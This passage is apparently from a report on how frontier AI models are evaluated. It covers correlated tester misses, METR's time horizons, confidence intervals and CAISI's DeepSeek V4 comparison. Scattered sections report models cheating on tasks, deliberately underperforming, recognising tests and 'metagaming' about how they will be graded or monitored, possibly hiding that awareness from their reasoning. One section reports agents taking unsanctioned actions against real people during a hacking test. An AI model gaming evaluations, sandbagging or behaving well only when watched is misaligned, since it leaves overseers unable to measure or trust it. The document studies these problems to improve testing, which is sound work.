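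The right harness also depends on the claim being tested. To show that one model is better than another, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build, even if that makes comparison with other models harder. A safeguard test needs the strongest credible attack. Irregular reports the success rate of whichever harness did best, which suits an estimate of the most a model can do. UK AISI's repeated runs on one network suit the comparison with GPT-5.5. Neither Irregular's account nor OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's tests gives the token budget, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the setup.

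Evaluators also need to check for things that distort a score. OpenAI lists cheating, refusals, unsolvable tasks, answers the model saw in training, and deliberate underperformance. Correcting for these can change a result substantially. METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once human reviewers removed successes gained by cheating. Two evaluators who handled cheating differently could therefore report these two different estimates for identical behaviour.

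Comparisons between models can mislead even when one organisation runs all the tests. UK AISI had Sol's full written reasoning but not the earlier models', so it warned against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons that depended on reasoning. An apparent rise in scheming might only mean that the testers could see more of it.

OpenAI is an interested party, since a developer may prefer a standard that gives it grounds to question an unwelcome score. But the guidance can also work against developers, because it treats avoidable failure to bring out a capability as a measurement error, and such errors make a model look safer than it is.

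### When a second test is worth having

Suppose two testers each look for the same flaw, and they miss it with probabilities m₁ and m₂. Their misses may be correlated, with correlation r. The probability that both miss it is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose each tester misses the flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent (r = 0), both miss it 9% of the time. At r = 0.5, both miss it 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of the time. At r = 1, both miss it 30% of the time, so the second test doesn't reduce the risk. When both testers have the same miss rate m, adding the second test reduces the risk by m(1 − m)(1 − r), so lowering the correlation from 1 to 0.5 helps as much as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.

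The second tester's skill matters as well as its independence. If it misses a flaw only 10% of the time, the two testers together miss that flaw at most 10% of the time, even if the first tester misses everything the second one does. UK AISI's jailbreaks may be an example. UK AISI looked for the same kind of weakness as the private teams, with similar visibility into the safeguards, and still found new jailbreaks.

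Nobody has measured r for AI evaluators, but the GPT-5.6 tests show several things that would raise it, including shared tasks. OpenAI's in-house virology test consists of 350 questions from SecureBio, and Sol scored 55.5% on it. SecureBio measured Sol at 53.5% on its own Virology Capabilities Test. The similar scores are some evidence that both organizations ran their tests properly, but if the questions leave out an important skill, neither organization would notice.

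METR concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had failed, so it based this conclusion on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. If OpenAI's scores were too low, METR would also have underestimated Sol's capabilities.

Weak elicitation raises r when several testers use the same poor setup. OpenAI tries to prevent this by advising evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asking them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This should make each tester less likely to miss a capability, but it also makes their methods more alike. It makes sense to treat the Codex baseline as a minimum and let testers decide what else to run, as SecureBio did when it took OpenAI's suggestions but kept control of its methods.

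The testers also saw the model at about the same late stage, so another tester at that stage would not have revealed bad behaviour by an earlier version that OpenAI was using internally.

The most difficult source of correlation is a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass every evaluation it recognises, whoever runs it. OpenAI tracks a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, particularly when given impossible coding tasks. OpenAI compares such tests to exams whose questions the model has already seen.

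By contrast, Apollo found that Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test less often than a version of GPT-5.5 did, in 16% of samples against 43%. Apollo warned that this could mean either less awareness or awareness that no longer shows in the written reasoning. In one of Apollo's assessments of deliberate underperformance, Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. UK AISI saw awareness in 3.2% of samples in one sabotage test and 9% in another. These percentages come from different tasks and definitions, so they cannot be combined into a single rate, but they show that the problem affected government, private and in-house tests.

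Changing the kind of test helps more here than adding another tester. When OpenAI replayed real conversations and coding sessions and had Sol write the next step, it found almost no metagaming. METR thinks evaluators can't check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Developers could make r easier to estimate by publishing how much their testers' findings overlap. Suppose two teams each find 20 jailbreaks, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, which suggests that it finds about half of all jailbreaks. Its 20 would then be half of a total of about 40, of which about 10 are undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If the teams tend to miss the same jailbreaks, the true total is higher. OpenAI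 could publish these counts without revealing how any jailbreak works, but the system card doesn't include them.

### What another test costs

A second tester adds false alarms as well as discoveries. If each tester wrongly reports a serious problem 10% of the time, and a company delays release when either reports one, two independent testers cause a needless delay 19% of the time. Requiring both to agree would cut this to 1%. But with the miss rates used above, the company would fail to act on a real flaw 51% of the time, which is worse than having one tester. It makes more sense to let either tester raise an alarm and have the other quickly try to reproduce the problem.

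The value of the second test also depends on how likely the flaw is. If the chance is 10% and r is 0.5, the second test reduces the chance of an undetected flaw by 0.1 × 10.5%, or about one percentage point. If the flaw would do $1 billion of damage, and the company would fix it once it knew, the test is worth up to about $10 million in staff time, delay and false alarms. If the flaw would do $1 million of damage, the test is worth only about $10,000, which would hardly pay for a week of expert work.

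Tests can themselves cause harm, because testers often switch safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. OpenAI also reported that its models reached the public internet during tests by UK AISI, which had allowed access on purpose, and by Irregular, which had meant its tests to be isolated. Each additional organisation that runs such tests adds another place where containment can fail.

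### Dividing the work by risk

The main argument for giving each evaluator a different risk is that good evaluators are scarce. If two testers who each miss 30% of flaws divide two equally serious risks between them, each risk has a 70% chance of detection. If both test the same risk, its chance of detection rises to at most 91%, and the other goes untested. If the testers' misses are independent, overlap is better only when one risk's expected harm is more than 3.3 times the other's. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, the threshold rises to 6.7 times.

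Dividing the work also lets each organisation develop the tests it knows most about. Governments can draw on their classified knowledge, and a specialist such as SecureBio can recruit virologists to write questions. Developers can use material that nobody else has, such as the 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research that a model must find in one of its evaluations. These bugs took experienced staff hours or days to solve. Outsiders would struggle to build that test, though they could check how OpenAI ran and scored it.

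A strict division has a serious drawback, because each risk would depend on one organisation's judgement. If that organisation used a weak harness or could not publish its results, nobody else would have the evidence to correct it. The case for deliberate overlap is strongest for safeguards against hacking, because attackers need only one jailbreak and several skilled teams kept finding different ways past the safeguards. It is weaker for routine knowledge tests, which another team can usually check by rerunning a sample.

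The publicly known outside testing of GPT-5.6 focused more on hacking than this reasoning supports. UK AISI, Irregular and the red teams all tested the model's hacking ability, which was also the government's stated reason for concern. Only one outside evaluator is known to have tested its biological capability, which OpenAI placed in the same "High" risk category. CAISI may also have tested biological capability, since biosecurity is part of its remit, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said so.

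## METR's time horizons: what a small set of tasks can show

Cheating was only part of the reason METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even under METR's standard scoring, the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, because few of METR's tasks are hard enough to reveal the limits of such a model. Most tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem, whether a government or a private group runs them. Good tasks are expensive, so test sets are small and luck has a large effect on the results.

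### How METR obtains a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first measures the time each task takes people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses expert estimates for those.

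METR then uses a small development set of tasks to set up the model with suitable tools, and runs it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating. The work takes at least one or two weeks per model.

The last step is to fit a curve for the chance of success against task length. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve is

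P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50% for any β. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, a model would succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, because the people it times have never seen the problem before. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

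### Too few long tasks

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the confidence intervals narrowed. But models improved so fast that the new tasks were soon not enough. In early March, METR's time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

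To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve beyond the longest ones depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake METR had made in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

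Adding long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Long tasks may also be less realistic. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's tasks have to be fully self-contained, while most work that takes people over 16 hours is not.

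### The November 2026 update

METR published harder tasks and new estimates on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

The paper's title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Human working time is a less useful scale for models that outperform the people whose times were used to set it. METR also wants to know whether models could take over AI research, which involves decisions that no program can score.

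The update therefore includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says that the staff found none of the designs useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks is little evidence of how much a model has improved on hard-to-score ones.

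### The trend and the level

The rate at which time horizons grow is better established than any single model's horizon. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, though it often comes from a few people or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include that uncertainty, which widened the models' uncertainty intervals by 14%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

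If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is wider, spanning about 13 months of progress.

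An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons probably reflected this flat stretch, which matters less for current models because their horizons are far above 30 minutes.

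### How uncertain a score is

Small samples make the results of any test uncertain, and this is easier to see in simpler tests. If a model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, it scores 80%, but it would probably score differently on another 50 questions of the same kind. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

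One good method for small tests is the Wilson interval. For an observed score p on n questions, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The intervals for a score of 80% are as follows.

| Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

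The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so an evaluator needs about four times as many questions to halve it.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. If one model gets 80% on 50 questions and another gets 70% on a different 50, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. The scores of two equally good models would differ by at least 10 points about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference would need about 290 questions for each model.

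Giving both models the same questions helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. But 50 questions are still too few here. In the most favourable case, the better model solves every question the other solves, plus five more. If the models were equally good, all five of those questions would favour the same model about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

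### Clean records and danger thresholds

A test with no failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it holds through 60 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is about 5% when p = 4.9%. Sixty attempts without a failure are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. For n attempts without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so evaluators would need about 3,000 such attempts to bring it down to one in a thousand.

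The same arithmetic applies to capabilities. METR runs a model six times on each task, and a model that fails all six could still have a 39% chance of solving the task on any given attempt. At that rate, a malicious user with unlimited attempts would probably succeed before long.

Developers who set danger thresholds have to make decisions from these uncertain scores. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores 50% or more, and the model's true success rate is 55%. On a 20-item test, the model has a 25% chance of getting 9 or fewer right and being wrongly cleared. With 200 items, the chance of wrongly clearing it is about 7%. Small tests also produce more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 45% has a 41% chance of reaching the threshold on 20 items and a 9% chance on 200.

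A developer with only 20 items could lower the alarm threshold to 8 correct answers. It would then clear the model with the 55% rate only 6% of the time. But it would also flag the model with the 45% rate three times out of four, and even a model with a true rate of 30% would be flagged 23% of the time. This may be a good trade if the danger is a pathogen and a false alarm means two more weeks of testing. Outsiders can judge the choice only if the developer publishes the number of items along with the score and the threshold.

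### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Evaluators who report error bars mostly use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should not use this formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

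The formula calculates the uncertainty from the observed score, so a lucky score also makes the uncertainty look small. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the error bar has no width, as though the evaluator had proved that the model never fails. At 19 out of 20, the range is 85% to 105%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval calculates the uncertainty separately for each possible true success rate, and gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20 and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20.

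If a model's true success rate is 90% and the test has 10 questions, the model gets all 10 right 35% of the time. When it does, the simple 95% interval shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 65% of the time, instead of 95%. This is a practical problem in safety testing, where scores near 0% or 100% are common because evaluators often look for rare failures.

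Bowyer and colleagues checked several methods on 80,000 simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for which they knew the true rates. Intervals from the simple formula contained the true rate much less often than they should have, as did intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws from the observed results to see how much the average varies. The Wilson interval did well, and so did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely. The main simulation also made every true rate equally likely, which favoured the Bayesian method but not the Wilson interval.

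METR also bootstraps its intervals, and they could be too narrow at the long end of its scale, where it has only a few dozen tasks. However, Bowyer and colleagues did not study time horizons, and METR's full test set is larger than the small ones they simulated.

### Related questions and repeated runs

All these calculations assume independent questions. In practice, a test may ask five questions about one document, or set several hacking tasks on similar computer systems, and a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. If each group has m questions and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

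n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 questions in groups of five and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 33. A score of 80% would then have an interval from about 64% to 90%, not 71% to 87%. Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups.

METR's six runs on each task form such a group. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, ρ would be about 0.67, and six runs on one task would provide only as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks. If newer models are similarly consistent on long tasks, 186 runs on METR's 31 longest tasks provide about as much information as 43 independent runs.

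This is enough to explain much of the width of METR's intervals. If all 31 tasks took people 16 hours and a model succeeded in half its runs, the interval for its true success rate would be about 36% to 64%. On a curve with β = 1, those rates correspond to horizons of 9 and 29 hours. METR would need more tasks to narrow the interval. More runs would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

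CAISI and its parent agency have published a statistical framework, NIST AI 800-3, that separates these two sources of uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely by running the same questions many times, but generalised accuracy stays uncertain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. A clear difference between two models on one test is therefore not always good evidence that they differ on that kind of question in general.

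The distinction also shows that the usual error bars can be too wide. When an evaluator wants to know only the accuracy on a fixed set of questions, the simple formula adds irrelevant uncertainty about how the questions were selected. This does not contradict Bowyer and colleagues, who were estimating a model's underlying success rate. Safety decisions nearly always need generalised accuracy, because an attacker is unlikely to ask the test's exact questions.

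NIST recommends that evaluators say which of the two they are measuring, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. It can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. The method requires more assumptions than an average does. Evaluators can check some of them, but this is difficult with only 20 or 30 items.

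An interval of this kind doesn't account for a bias that all the questions share. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, reworded the questions in eight small tests and gave them to seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average across rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. They suggest testing several wordings of each question and treating those wordings as one group. Frontier models are probably less sensitive to phrasing, but METR thinks the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

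### What a few hard tasks can show

A small test can be more informative than a large one if its questions better match the model's ability. Evaluators learn most about that ability from questions the model has about an even chance of getting right. In the simplest statistical models of testing, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.001 for a question the model gets right 99.9% of the time. A thousand such easy questions therefore provide about as much information as four with even odds. They would give a score with a narrow confidence interval but reveal almost nothing about the model's limits.

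Hard, realistic tests are often small because experts have to write them. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost around $2 million, and a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. They accept that such tests represent real work better and are less likely to leak into training data, but they object to the error bars.

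If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, without cheating, the evaluator knows that it can, even if its success rate remains very uncertain. Failures on a few tasks are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since it might have succeeded with another attempt, a better setup or a slightly different target.

In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take that estimate literally, because there were few long tasks and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. But the test set included 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model's results on them were part of why Cotra decided the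 January forecast had been much too conservative. The evidence could not distinguish a 6-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, but it was enough to show that progress was faster than expected.

Realistic tasks can also lower an estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Six models and one employer are a small sample, but adding more benchmark questions would not have revealed this shortfall.

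## The DeepSeek V4 evaluation: what secret test questions fix and what they hide

Even a test with thousands of questions can mislead if the model has already seen them. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many published tests and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. An evaluator can avoid contamination by keeping the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them.

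CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, relied heavily on secret questions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the model in April with weights that anyone can download. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own test results had made the model look much closer to that frontier.

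### How CAISI measured the gap

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and fixed the list in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. It describes two as held-out, meaning that the tasks are not public. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

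CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to rule out setup errors. On tasks that require tools, all the models used the same simple agent software and had the same token budget.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The margins come from CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 and are one standard error, so 95% margins would be about twice as wide.

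| Test | Domain | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71 ± 3 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81 ± 2 | 79 | 73 | 74 ± 3 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78 ± 3 | 60 | 41 | 44 ± 5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 ± 3 | 72 | 74 | 74 ± 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 ± 2 | 91 | 87 | 90 ± 2 |
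| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 ± 0 | 92 | 90 | 97 ± 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 ± 1 | 95 | 93 | 96 ± 1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 ± 1 | 94 | 92 | 96 ± 1 |

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

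P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. Because the method accounts for question difficulty, it can place models that were given different tests on one scale. CAISI reports ability on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of success.

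GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 999 ± 27, DeepSeek V4 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46 (95% margins). If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's judgment that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

### How much depends on the secret tests

DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 33.5 percentage points on the two non-public tests and 9 points on the seven public ones. Most of the public gap comes from CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking challenges. Without it, the average public gap is 4 points.

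DeepSeek V4 scored 16.5 points below Opus 4.6 on the non-public tests, but 0.7 points above it on the six public tests other than CTF-Archive. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so anyone who looked only at those six tests would have put DeepSeek less than three months behind.

CAISI's weighting makes the difficult tests more important. CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive was the only hacking test run on DeepSeek V4, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. With these weights, the average gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 is 20 points. The two non-public tests contribute 10 of those points, CTF-Archive contributes 7.8, and the other six tests together contribute 2.2. An Elo score isn't a weighted average of percentages,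 so this is only a rough guide to the headline result. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also attribute the large Elo difference to PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive.

Some of the public tests were too easy for scores to show a large gap, so it helps to compare the odds of success instead. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds were 2.7 times DeepSeek's, although their scores were only 6 points apart. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds were 4.5 times DeepSeek's. Comparing odds narrows the contrast between public and secret tests but does not remove it. SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience had room for a larger gap, yet GPT-5.5's odds on them were only 1.5 and 1.3 times DeepSeek's.

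### Contaminated scores or a biased test

One explanation is that DeepSeek had trained V4 on material similar to the public tests, which raised its scores without making it equally good at new tasks. This could happen without cheating, since SWE-Bench Verified, for example, uses real problems from popular public software projects, and both the problems and their solutions are easy to find online. DeepSeek V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on that test and 34 points behind on PortBench, though both measure software engineering. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, later trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 36 on PortBench.

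Contamination does not easily explain the CTF-Archive result, though, because that test is public and DeepSeek V4's gap was wider there than on either secret test. Chinese models may simply be weaker at hacking. CAISI had found something similar in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 40% on Cybench, another public set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests.

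The scores of GPT-5.4 mini also fit poorly with the contamination theory. DeepSeek V4 beat this small American model by an average of 2.6 points on the public tests and by 3 points on PortBench. If training on public tests had inflated DeepSeek's scores more than OpenAI's, DeepSeek's lead should have shrunk or disappeared on PortBench. This comparison is inconclusive because the margin of error on DeepSeek's PortBench score is too wide, and contamination could have inflated both models' scores equally. PortBench may also mainly separate the very best models from all the others.

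The competing explanation is that CAISI's tasks or setup favoured some models. Brand and Lambert object to the simple agent software, which gives a model a command line and runs it in a loop until its budget runs out. Developers train their models for richer software such as Claude Code, so simple software may not bring out the models' full ability. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. In July it found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. However, simple software would distort the comparison only if it held DeepSeek V4 back more than its competitors, and Brand and Lambert do not show that it did. They also disagree about the closed models' true lead, which Lambert thinks is larger.

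CAISI is also not a neutral party. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first such evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". That evaluation found the widest gaps in software and hacking, so CAISI knew where Chinese models were weak when it chose the tests for V4. Fixing the list in advance stops an evaluator from choosing tests after seeing the results, but not from choosing domains where it expects a particular result. These domains are still worth testing, because hacking matters for national security and the older tests were becoming too easy.

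CAISI also published results that favoured DeepSeek. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have had little reason to publish the V4 result.

New experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Evaluators could write problems like those in SWE-Bench Verified, using software changes made after all the models had finished training. If DeepSeek V4's score fell much more than GPT-5.5's, that would be good evidence that contamination had inflated DeepSeek's original score. Evaluators could also rerun PortBench with each model's preferred harness. If the gap shrank a lot, the original setup would have caused much of it. Programmers from outside CAISI could check whether PortBench's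 tasks depend on languages or tools that some developers emphasise in training. CAISI could arrange both the rerun and the outside check without making any of the tasks public.

### How many months behind

CAISI noted that DeepSeek's published scores put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek (2026) claimed less in its technical report, estimating from reasoning tests that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree about whether the lag is 3 to 6 months or 8. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests that the lag feels longer than DeepSeek admitted, while an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations finds DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

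On Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the countries widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that shows the gap staying fairly steady.

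Even on a single index, a model's lag in months depends on how the evaluator counts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released three days before DeepSeek V4, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, and either figure could reasonably serve as its lag.

CAISI's margins of error cover little of this uncertainty. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier gained 460 Elo points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on DeepSeek's score equals about two weeks of progress, much less than the difference between the estimates of its lag.

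The margins are narrow partly because the statistical model assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability on every question. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 should have about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of success on any given task, but DeepSeek V4 scored higher on four of the seven public tests. It is relatively strong in mathematics and science and relatively weak in hacking and PortBench. Its overall score therefore depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes and how it weights them.

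Item response theory has other problems when applied to AI. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated results under 18,000 conditions based on six common benchmarks. AI evaluators have few models and thousands of questions, the opposite of most human exams. Some standard estimation methods became impractical with that many questions. Those that remained practical sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities were unevenly distributed. CAISI's 35 models are few by the standards of human testing, but its published descriptions don't name the estimation software, so it is hard to know how far these findings apply.

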